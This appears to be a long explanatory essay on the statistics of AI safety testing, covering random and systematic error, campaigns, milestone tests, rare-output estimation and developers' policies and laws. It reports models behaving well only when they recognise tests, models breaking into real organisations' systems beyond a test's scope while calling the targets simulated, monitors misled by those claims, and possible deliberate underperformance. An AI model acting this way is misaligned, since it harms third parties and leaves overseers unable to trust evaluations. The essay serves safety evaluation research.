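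Running more tests does not correct the error that arises when a model recognises tests and behaves well in them. If a model would misbehave in 5% of real tasks, but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves well in those, it will misbehave in about 0.5% of tests. A developer that runs 1,000 tests will see about five cases of misbehaviour, and one that runs 100,000 will see about 500. The larger sample measures the 0.5% more precisely, but that figure is still only a tenth of the rate in real tasks. If the model recognises every test and follows one strategy throughout, the whole set is equivalent to a single family of prompts with a correlation of 1, so its effective sample size is one.

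Recognising a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% of runs its reasoning included a statement that its tools' responses were fabricated. It might have acted more carefully if it had taken the targets to be real. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a problem, because Mythos 5 had described real people as simulated while attacking them.

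Testers have no reliable way to measure how often models recognise tests. They can read a model's reasoning or ask it afterwards what the test was for, but the two methods can give very different results. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of runs, but identified an alignment test 45% of the time when researchers asked what the exercise was for. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

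### What Anthropic's transcript searches found

Even a very large dataset can leave out the cases that matter. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what a model wrote and did, from tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet.

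Anthropic's search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. The AI agent used for the search had overlooked a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff found this set in August while gathering files for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Rereading the original 141,000 transcripts would never have revealed this incident, because it was not among them.

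Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many, including records from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but nothing else as serious.

The second search was more reassuring because it covered places where nobody had looked. But Claude would not have reviewed an incident that left none of the signs the initial scan looked for. Finding all four known incidents is also weak evidence that the search would find others. Even if the four count as independent tests, the search could still miss up to 53% of similar incidents, at 95% confidence. AI reviewers can also make the same mistakes as the models they check. In Anthropic's tests, a separate set of monitors that read a model's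 reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claims that its environment was simulated.

Four incidents in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million, is not a useful estimate of how often the models attack real systems, because most of the transcripts came from situations where the model had little opportunity or reason to attack one.

AISI's test put models in a situation where such behaviour was much more likely. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. That is 21% of runs, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 10% to 36% if the runs were independent. AISI's *Incident Report*, which covers all 122 runs with seven models, records only one other such run, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6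 Sol.

The 43 runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. AISI had also allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to complete without breaking its limits. The 21% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the model would behave this way elsewhere, but the nine runs do prove that it can. Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and none had included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no intended solution within its scope.

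A clean record also covers only the behaviour that someone checked for. After the incident, AISI began searching its older tests for similar behaviour, and it had scanned about 40,000 transcripts by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

### Random and systematic error

Random error comes from chance in which tests a developer runs and how the model responds. Running four times as many independent tests halves it. Systematic error shifts results in the same direction every time, so it stays the same size however many tests the developer runs. Using similar prompts mainly increases random error, and adding new families of prompts reduces it. Systematic error arises when elicitation is weak, the tests are unrepresentative or the model recognizes that it is being tested, and only a different kind of test can reduce it.

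The two simulated studies of Mythos 5's successors show how much test design can affect results. In Anthropic's recreation of its own incidents, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions roughly 30% of the time. In the study by Järviniemi and colleagues, the same models tried to deliver malicious code in 1% and 0.3% of runs, respectively. Even if the 30% figure came from only 100 runs, random error would put it between about 21% and 39%. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the scenarios and in which actions the researchers counted, so more runs of either test would not close it.

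Comparing two results can remove a systematic error that affects both equally. Anthropic trusts its automated graders more for comparing results across conditions than for estimating a single rate, because a grader that is too strict will be too strict in both conditions. Comparing an older model with a newer one that recognises tests more often does not remove the error caused by test recognition, because that error is larger for the newer model.

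Systematic error also limits how much a clean result can lower the odds that a model is unsafe. Suppose an unsafe model would normally produce a hit in 1% of tests, and a safe model would never produce one. Suppose also that the tests might be blind, meaning they would never detect the capability in an unsafe model. The table shows the factor by which a clean result lowers these odds.

| Clean tests | No chance that the tests are blind | 1% chance | 10% chance |
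|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 300 | 20 | 17 | 6.9 |
| 1,000 | 23,000 | just under 100 | just under 10 |
| 100,000 | practically unlimited | just under 100 | just under 10 |

A developer that starts from even odds and has a loss ratio of 100 needs to reduce those odds a hundredfold. If there is a 10% chance that its tests cannot detect the capability at all, no number of clean results will be enough, and running more tests after the first few hundred adds almost nothing. It would do better to spend the rest of its budget on finding out whether the tests can detect the capability.

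## How to learn more from few tests

A developer that can run only a few tests can choose tests that an unsafe model would rarely pass. It can also split a long task into stages, extrapolate from near misses, or search for failures directly. These methods all reduce the number of tests needed by relying on assumptions, which the developer usually cannot check with those tests.

### Campaigns that separate safe models from unsafe ones

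In an attack campaign, an expert or an automated attacker works on a model for hours or days, adapting each attempt to the last response. Kaur values a campaign by two probabilities. One is the chance, u, that it succeeds against an unsafe model, and the other is the chance, s, that it succeeds against an acceptable one. A clean campaign, which brings out nothing dangerous, lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by the factor

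(1 − s) / (1 − u)

If campaigns succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single clean campaign cuts the odds that a model is unsafe ninefold. If an unsafe model has a hit rate of 0.1% and an acceptable one has a hit rate of 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 clean results from ordinary prompts to cut the odds as much. Kaur chose these rates as illustrations, and the table shows how much the results depend on them.

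| Success against unsafe models | Success against acceptable models | Cut in the odds from one clean campaign | Ordinary prompts worth the same | Clean campaigns for a hundredfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9-fold | 4,400 | 3 |
| 90% | 50% | 5-fold | 3,200 | 3 |
| 90% | 85% | 1.5-fold | 810 | 12 |
| 61% | 10% | 2.3-fold | 1,700 | 6 |
| 30% | 10% | 1.3-fold | 500 | 19 |

As with saturated tests, a campaign in which no attack appears to succeed is weak evidence of safety if the attack usually appears to beat acceptable models too, perhaps because graders mistake harmless advice for dangerous advice. Readers therefore need to know how often the attack appears to beat acceptable models, which developers leave out when they publish only an attack success rate.

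To measure u, the developer has to run the same campaign against a positive control. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build models with a known capability but almost never report how often their methods succeed against these models. Without that figure, it is unclear whether a clean campaign reflects a safe model or a weak attack. A few runs against the control cannot establish a high success rate. If nine campaigns out of ten succeed, the true rate could be as low as 61% at 95% confidence, and a clean campaign against the new model then cuts the odds only 2.3-fold. Showing that the rate is at least 90% would take 29 successes in 29 campaigns.

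The other rate, s, is harder to measure because doing so requires a model known to be acceptable. A developer can instead use a cautious upper limit for s, which gives a lower limit on the value of a clean campaign. The control must also resemble the model under test. If the new model recognises the campaign as a test and hides its ability, but the control does not, the success rate measured on the control will be too high for the new model.

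Each message depends on the last reply, so the whole campaign counts as one trial. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the formula by counting each message as a separate trial, because this multiplies the apparent evidence by the number of messages. A second trial needs a different operator or random seed and can't carry anything over from the first.

### Breaking a long task into milestones

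Some dangerous tasks, such as an agent setting up its own computing infrastructure, take many steps. An agent may almost never complete such a task in testing, so testers learn little from seeing it fail every full attempt. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues introduced a method that divides the task into ordered milestones. For each milestone, testers set up the environment as if the agent had already completed the earlier steps, then run the agent several times from that point.

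Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues took their four-step example from one of those evaluations, in which two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten runs at every milestone. At 97.5% confidence, the worst case consistent with 40 failures is an agent that succeeds about 8.8% of the time at every milestone. Its chance of passing all four is then 0.088⁴, or about one in 16,600. Forty failures at the complete task would show only that the agent succeeds less than 8.8% of the time. Showing that its success rate is below one in 16,600 by testing the complete task would take about 61,000 runs, all of them failures.

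In real use, the agent may try repeatedly, and its overall chance then depends on what a failure costs it. Suppose every failure sends the agent back to the start. To finish, it needs four successes in a row, and in B attempts at individual milestones there are B − 3 places where such a run could end. This gives a simple limit:

chance of completing the task ≤ (B − 3) × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

p₁ to p₄ are the success rates at the four milestones. With 169 attempts, the limit is 166 divided by 16,600, or just under 1%. A more exact computer calculation raises the maximum number of attempts to 185. If the agent instead keeps its progress, any four successes are enough. Its chance of getting them is about 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven, so the maximum falls to ten.

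The gap widens as the number of attempts grows. To keep the risk below one in 10,000 over a million attempts, a developer would need about 1,200 clean tests if failures erase all progress, and about 16 million if they erase none. Many agents can save files and resume their work, and a hacker who has stolen a password still has it after the next step fails. A developer that assumes failures erase all progress should therefore be able to explain what would erase it. If the agent can save its progress at only some points, the developer should run most of its tests on the longest stretches between those points.

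Multiplying the success rates assumes that no hidden factor makes the agent good at every milestone. Suppose that in one campaign out of 20 the agent finds a strategy that works at every milestone. Separate tests would show a 5% success rate at each milestone, and multiplication would put the chance of four successes in a row at one in 160,000, but the agent would complete the task 5% of the time. The calculation also fails if the agent can skip a milestone, or if it does better from a position it reached by itself than from one that testers prepared. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Højmark and colleagues, which found that milestone estimates can understate how often agents complete whole tasks.

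### Forecasting from near misses

A model that gives a harmless answer may still have come close to giving a dangerous one. Each prompt has some probability of producing dangerous content, and testers can estimate that probability even if they never see the content. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses the highest of these probabilities in a small sample of prompts to forecast the highest among the far larger number users will send.

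Suppose one prompt in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁶ probability of producing the content, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻⁴ probability. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it will keep shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, to about 2.7 for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000. The riskiest prompt in 100,000 would then produce the content about 1.7% of the time, even though the riskiest in a sample of 1,000 did so only about 0.01% of the time.

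In practice, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to the score −log(−log p) and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, gives a reason to expect a nearly straight line on this scale. With so few points, the forecast is sensitive to chance. If the one-in-100 figure in the example had been 10⁻⁵, the forecast would have been 0.28% instead of 1.7%.

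The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 computer-generated requests for each. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about a factor of 50, so some errors must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous kind of error. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

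Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled full responses and searched them for a key term. Their forecasts of whether the riskiest prompt would produce the term more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases. Angell and colleagues instead used estimates of the probability of any harmful response. From 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests, they forecast the worst case in the other 70%, with good results. But the set came from only 309 original requests, so nearly every request in the 70% had the same original as some request in the 30%.

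Forecasting how a model will respond to a new kind of request is much harder. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used Jones and colleagues' method to forecast how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word when given real users' prompts that had been marked as toxic. Their worst-case forecasts were too low for all eleven open models they tested, in one example by a factor of about 60.

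They trace such errors partly to tails that do not follow a straight line, and partly to samples that leave out a rare but dangerous kind of prompt. In one of their artificial tests, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A sample of 44 prompts would have an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts would contain about three. No method of fitting the line can correct for the missing attacks if the common prompts carry no information about the rare ones.

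Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its worst failures become predictable. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 and made the worst failures less severe. They caution that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, so developers should also check it with measurements not used in training.

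### Estimating the frequency of one rare output

Forecasting extends a trend across many prompts. A related group of methods estimates the probability of a single specified event too rare to see in ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared two approaches on very small language models. The methods estimated how often random inputs make a model choose a given word next, for each of many words. The true frequencies, measured with about four billion samples, ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

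The first approach uses importance sampling. It searches for inputs that make the word more likely, then reweights them. The second approach records the model's internal activations and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real samples into about four billion artificial ones. This assumes that the two parts are independent.

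Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. But importance sampling must find at least one input that produces the word, or its estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody could feasibly find an input that gives one particular code, but that code's frequency is easy to calculate because all codes are about equally likely.

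*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) also found that importance sampling often gives an estimate of zero for the rarest words, while recombining activations tends to overestimate their probability. Parulekar and Liu adapted multilevel splitting, which reaches a rare event in steps. If there are six thresholds, and one in ten of the samples that reach each threshold passes it, the event has a probability of one in a million. Testers can estimate each step from a modest number of samples.

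Their method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, recombining activations could do better because it tended to overestimate the danger. A developer with a high loss ratio therefore has a reason to prefer an estimator that tends to overestimate, provided the developer knows roughly by how much.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) report the largest efficiency gain so far. Like Angell and colleagues, they hold the prompt fixed and sample from an altered copy of the model that produces the event more often. They make the copy by retraining the model's weights while limiting how far it departs from the original. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary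 sampling, even counting the compute used for training. After training, 128 samples from a small model typically gave an estimate within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

The method needs no examples of the rare event, but it needs a score that shows during training whether the copy is getting closer to producing it. The copy may also learn only the easiest ways to produce the event, and the estimate will then usually be too low because the samples leave out the other ways. Yang and colleagues tested models of up to 2.6 billion parameters on events whose true probabilities they could check. Judging whether an agent has sabotaged a project is much harder than checking whether a word appears.

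All of these estimators need access to the model's internals. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used only prompts and responses, so they could test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They started with random prompts, kept those that produced the longest responses, varied them and repeated the process with a higher length threshold each time. They then multiplied the fractions that passed each threshold to estimate how often a model would produce an extremely long answer, using as few as 200 responses.

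Length suits this procedure because every response falls somewhere on the scale. A test that records only whether a model produced a working recipe for a toxin would show no progress until the model succeeded. The prompts also came from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues say the results should not be read as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

### Why an unsuccessful search is hard to interpret

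Directed search tests a system in the situations where it seems most likely to fail. In an early demonstration, *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind tested programs that drove a simulated car or kept a simulated human body standing. The finished programs failed too rarely to show a pattern, so the researchers trained a predictor on failures by earlier, weaker versions of the same programs. They then drew many random starting situations and ran the finished program only on the one the predictor rated most dangerous.

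The typical driving program crashed about once in 1,000 random trials, but the search found a crash in about five. For the simulated body, the search cut the number of trials needed to find a fall from about 110,000 to 33. Random testing of the simulated body would have needed more trials than were used in training to have a 95% chance of finding a single fall.

Estimating how often the programs failed was harder. To get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, the directed method needed 750 trials for driving, while random testing needed 11,000. For the simulated body, the directed method needed 15,000 trials and random testing needed 510,000. These savings of 14-fold and 34-fold are much smaller than the savings in finding one failure, because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure in proportion to how often it occurs.

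The same problem makes an unsuccessful search hard to interpret. The formula for clean results requires tests drawn at random from the situations of interest, and a search is designed not to draw at random. If the search finds no failures, reweighting gives an estimate of zero, however poor the search was. Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler search that replayed every situation in which a program had failed during training. For one of the simulated bodies, this search found no failures, although the program still fell in other situations.

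If a developer knew that the search made every kind of failure at least 100 times as common as in normal use, it could calculate a limit on the failure rate in normal use. For example, 300 trials without a failure would put the rate below 1% in the search and below 0.01% in normal use. But the developer would have to know this even about failures that nobody has thought of. The predictor used by Uesato and colleagues relied on weaker versions of the system failing in similar ways, and when a capability first appears in a new model, there are no earlier examples to learn from.

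A more practical option is to treat the search as one of Kaur's campaigns and run it against a positive control, a model that testers have deliberately trained to have a dangerous capability. If the search usually finds that capability, finding nothing in the new model counts as evidence of safety, though it still does not show how often users would encounter a failure. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can also overstate the danger by finding failures so rare that they would never occur in practice. This matters less for a weapons capability than for accidental harm, because an attacker would be searching too.

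### What each method can replace

| Method | What it can replace | What it cannot replace |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns with a positive control | Thousands of routine prompts, when the question is whether a skilled attacker could bring out the capability | A measurement of how often ordinary users would encounter the harm |
| Milestone tests | Tens of thousands of attempts at a complete task | Evidence that the agent has no other route and would do no better in real use |
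| Forecasts from near misses | A sample up to about 1,000 times larger, containing the same kinds of prompt | Tests of kinds of prompt that the sample leaves out |
| Estimates of rare outputs | Millions of samples for one prompt, or for one defined set of inputs | Tests of other prompts, and a reliable way to recognise harm |
| Directed search | Random testing, when the aim is to find failures and fix them | A limit on the failure rate when the search finds nothing |

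The choice of method also depends on the evaluator's access to the model. An outside evaluator who can only send prompts can still run campaigns, milestone tests and searches, but needs the developer to supply a positive control. Developers can also combine methods. For example, a directed search can find the harmful outputs that Angell and colleagues need to build their altered model. A positive control is just as useful for milestone tests, because ten failures at a milestone are weak evidence that a model lacks the skill if an agent known to have it would also have failed there.

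## What developers' policies require when tests cannot rule a capability out

When tests give no clear answer, a developer's written policy determines what happens next. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of these policies. Nine set conditions for halting a release and eight set conditions for halting development. Only seven state an intention to bring out a model's full capabilities during testing, and weaker tests could miss the capabilities that would trigger a halt.

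Most of the policies rely on capability thresholds. A threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which the developer must add safeguards. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe similar thresholds but differ in what the company must do when it can't tell whether a model has reached one.

### What each framework asks for

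Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in the version in force when the company released Claude Opus 4, let the company keep its ordinary safeguards for a much more capable model only if it showed that the model was unlikely to reach any of the policy's capability thresholds. This had to hold even after foreseeable improvements in widely available tools and training methods. The company had to identify the most likely routes to harm and run tests that gave "strong evidence that the model does not have the requisite skills". Its researchers also had to try to bring out those skills with the resources of a realistic attacker, using a version of the model without safety training, and forecast informally how much the results might improve before the next round of tests.

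If Anthropic could not show all this, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", then apply stronger safeguards and check whether the model might have reached the next threshold too. An inconclusive result therefore has the same consequence as a dangerous one, so a developer gains nothing by testing too little.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the rule. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, recommends that any developer whose model reaches a threshold make a "strong argument" that the model will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic presents this as a standard for the whole industry and does not commit to meeting it alone. It does commit to maintaining certain protections and to publishing a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including whether it believes they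 have crossed a threshold. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the assessment is adequate.

Under one threshold in the new policy, doubt still counts against the model. The threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that can access sensitive assets, and it applies once it is "plausible" that they could carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences. Anthropic expects that the safety argument can be fairly simple at first and rest mostly on what the systems cannot do.

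Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI first runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a dangerous level. A group of company leaders then reviews the results. It can conclude that the model has or has not reached that level, or ask for a deeper investigation, such as a laboratory study. The decision also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". If the scores stay below the thresholds, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action.

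OpenAI also treats any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do. Low scores are therefore a weak basis for clearing a model, as Barnett and Thiergart argued. Under the framework, the group decides how much to allow for capabilities the tests may have missed. The framework has no equivalent of Anthropic's old rule, although OpenAI has several times acted as if there were one.

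Google DeepMind defines its critical capability levels as the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route. Its evaluators look for signs that a model is approaching one of these levels. Google DeepMind (2025) added explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind published the latest version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), in April. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, welcomes a new set of tracked capability levels but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

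None of the three companies specifies a confidence level or a minimum number of tests for placing a model below a threshold. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic declined to set a pass mark for attacks on its safeguards because the right figure would depend on how quickly it could detect and fix a breach. METR notes that two smaller developers, xAI and Magic, rely more on numerical benchmarks. In its 2025 framework, for example, xAI accepts a model that answers fewer than one in 20 restricted queries. Using the method for clean results, a developer would need at least 59 tests, with no queries answered, to show this with 95% confidence.

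### Safety margins and early warnings

A developer can allow for uncertainty by acting before its tests show that a model has reached a threshold. The gap between the score at which it acts and the score it considers dangerous is a safety margin. This margin has to cover random variation in the test results, weak elicitation, and improvements before the next test.

Suppose experts consider a model dangerous if it can score 60% on a test of laboratory skills. The developer believes that a skilled attacker could get 10 points more out of the model than its own testers can, and that new tools might add 15 points before the next test. The model's true score in the developer's own tests must therefore be below 35%. With 100 questions, the developer can be 95% confident of this only if the model gets 26 or fewer right. With 1,000 questions, a score of about 32% would be low enough, because extra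 questions reduce the margin needed for chance, though not the 25 points allowed for attackers and new tools.

The other two parts are hard to estimate. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required a sixfold buffer in effective compute, a measure of training computation that also counts improvements in algorithms. Anthropic wanted its tests to give a warning well before a model reached the threshold. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions". It had relied on rough predictions instead.

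Anthropic removed the sixfold figure in October 2024. The new policy still used numbers to decide when to test, requiring a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months of improvements in how people train and use a model. But it left to judgement how far below the threshold the model had to be.

Google DeepMind's early-warning tests have an alert threshold, meant to flag a model that could reach a critical level before the next round of testing. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed this threshold for one type of cyberattack. In the model card, Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the critical level but that a version released within months might, so the company sped up its work on safeguards. The alert gives a developer time to prepare without treating the current model as dangerous, but it also causes more false alarms, because some models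 that trigger it will have no dangerous successor.

OpenAI also starts work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before making a formal finding. If a model may be deliberately underperforming in tests, the framework suggests using a cautious upper estimate of what it could do if it tried. For this, the developer needs an independent way to estimate how much ability the model may be hiding.

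### From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, eight days after the 2025 policy took effect. It applied stronger safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including filters that block dangerous exchanges and tighter protection of the model's weights. Anthropic called the step precautionary and provisional. It had not concluded that the model had reached the threshold, but said it could no longer clearly rule out the risk as it had for every earlier model.

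The system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a trial in which participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average (±13 points), while those who also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63% (±13 points), about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic's threat analysis suggested that a fivefold improvement would add significant risk, and that risk would stay acceptable if the improvement was 2.8-fold or less.

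The central estimate put the model on the acceptable side of both figures, but each group had only about ten people. If both averages were off by the full 13 points in opposite directions, the improvement could be as small as 1.3-fold or as large as 6.3-fold, a range too wide to place the model on either side of the threshold. Writing a plan is also only one part of making a weapon, so even a precise result would have left doubt about the other parts.

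In *Do the Biorisk Evaluations of AI Labs Actually Measure the Risk of Developing Bioweapons?* (2025), the research group Epoch AI found that models had quickly saturated many of the published biorisk tests, and that the tests left out much of the practical work of making a weapon. The tests were therefore not strong evidence that a model could enable an amateur to build one. This does not show that Anthropic was wrong to act, because its policy did not require evidence that the model was dangerous, and tests that cannot establish danger may be equally unable to rule it out.

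In July 2025, OpenAI took a similar position on ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and carry out tasks. The company treated the model as having reached its High level for biology, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

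The most direct evidence about novices comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Over several weeks in a real laboratory, the participants attempted tasks that resemble the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

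Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. None of these differences was statistically significant.

The estimates are imprecise because few participants succeeded. At 95% confidence, the true completion rate could be from 1.4% to 12.8% with AI and from 2.2% to 14.7% without it. The standard calculation for a ratio of two rates puts the AI group's rate between about a fifth of the internet group's rate and nearly three times that rate. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They would have needed about 320 people in each group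 to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6%.

Whether this trial supports a release depends on who has the burden of proof. The trial did not rule out a doubling of novices' success, so a developer that must rule that out could not use it to justify a release, but a regulator that must show harm before acting could not use it to block one either. The trial does count against the idea that the models of mid-2025 turned most novices into competent virologists, which their scores on written tests might have suggested.

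In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic already treated the model as able to help with known types of chemical and biological weapons. The next threshold in its policy concerns new weapons that could cause at least as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic counts a model as reaching this threshold if a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise need.

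In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached this level. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would warn of a sudden jump in ability. This doubt applies to early-warning tests in general, because a margin based on the usual pace of improvement does not protect against a model that improves much faster. Testing for the higher threshold is also harder than testing novices, because few specialists could set the tasks and mark the answers.

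### What the law requires as evidence

Laws on frontier models mostly require developers to publish their methods and results. Requirements about how strong the evidence must be are rarer.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes furthest. Developers can follow this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to METR, it requires them to test with scientific rigour and to define measurable tiers for each major risk, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They may go ahead only if they judge each risk acceptable after including a safety margin for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model and safeguards that attackers might get round. The Code therefore makes uncertainty count against release, but it lets each developer set its own criteria and does not prescribe a confidence level or the size of the margin.

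California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about that risk. A developer could be penalised for overstating its evidence or ignoring its own standard, but a weak standard satisfies the law if the developer describes it honestly and meets it.

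New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, similarly requires developers to publish frameworks and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill that the state legislature passed in 2025 would also have barred any release that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments agreed with the governor removed that prohibition. The prohibition would have given courts a standard for judging the release itself, though they would still have had to decide what evidence makes a risk unreasonable.

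OpenAI has written a separate document for such legal obligations, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes a procedure for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. In both Europe and California, then, how strong the evidence must be depends largely on what developers write in documents like this one.

### Who has to prove what

Even when a developer accepts the burden of proof, outsiders may be unable to tell whether it has met that burden. In *AI Companies' Eval Reports Mostly Don't Support Their Claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who monitors AI companies' safety practices, found that companies often reported that a model scored well on tests of dangerous skills, then concluded that it was safe without explaining how the results supported that conclusion. For instance, OpenAI's o3 model matched or beat human experts on several biology tests. OpenAI described it as close to the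 High threshold but did not explain why these scores put it below that threshold, or what score would have changed the company's conclusion.

The rules for safeguards have the same gap. **OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework** approves of the kinds of protection against misuse that OpenAI lists, but calls it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

Companies have some reason to withhold details, since a full account of a biology test could help an attacker. External reviewers who see the unpublished evidence could determine whether it supports the conclusion. Anthropic has committed to such a review only when a report both covers models that can largely automate AI research and omits important information from its public version. The company aims to make reviews more common, and the trust that helps oversee it can request one.

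A second dispute is about whether governments should wait for evidence of harm before they regulate. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue against waiting. They accept that evidence is valuable, but argue that a very high standard of proof leads governments to neglect risks that are new or hard to study, and that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used similar demands to delay regulation. The companies that would be regulated also hold much of the evidence about AI. Casper and colleagues therefore want early rules to focus on producing evidence, for example by requiring companies to document and assess their risks.

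Requiring expensive safeguards after an unclear result also gives the developer a reason to pay for better tests, which might show that the safeguards are unnecessary. When the developer can release the model after an unclear result, better tests can only give it reasons not to.

The opposing argument is that precaution also causes harm, and that its supporters often leave this out. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that a rule against any action that might cause serious harm would forbid regulation too, because regulation can also cause serious harm. For frontier models, the harms of precaution include less help for people who defend computer systems. Anthropic warns that a pause could also reduce safety, because if a careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

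Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and its argument depends on a prediction about competitors. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the situation "has not yet arisen" but treats it as likely enough to prepare for. It gave up a firm commitment because of a harm it expected but had not observed, which is itself precautionary reasoning. Both sides want to act before the evidence is complete, but they disagree about which mistake would be worse and which would be easier to reverse.

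### When the safeguards become expensive

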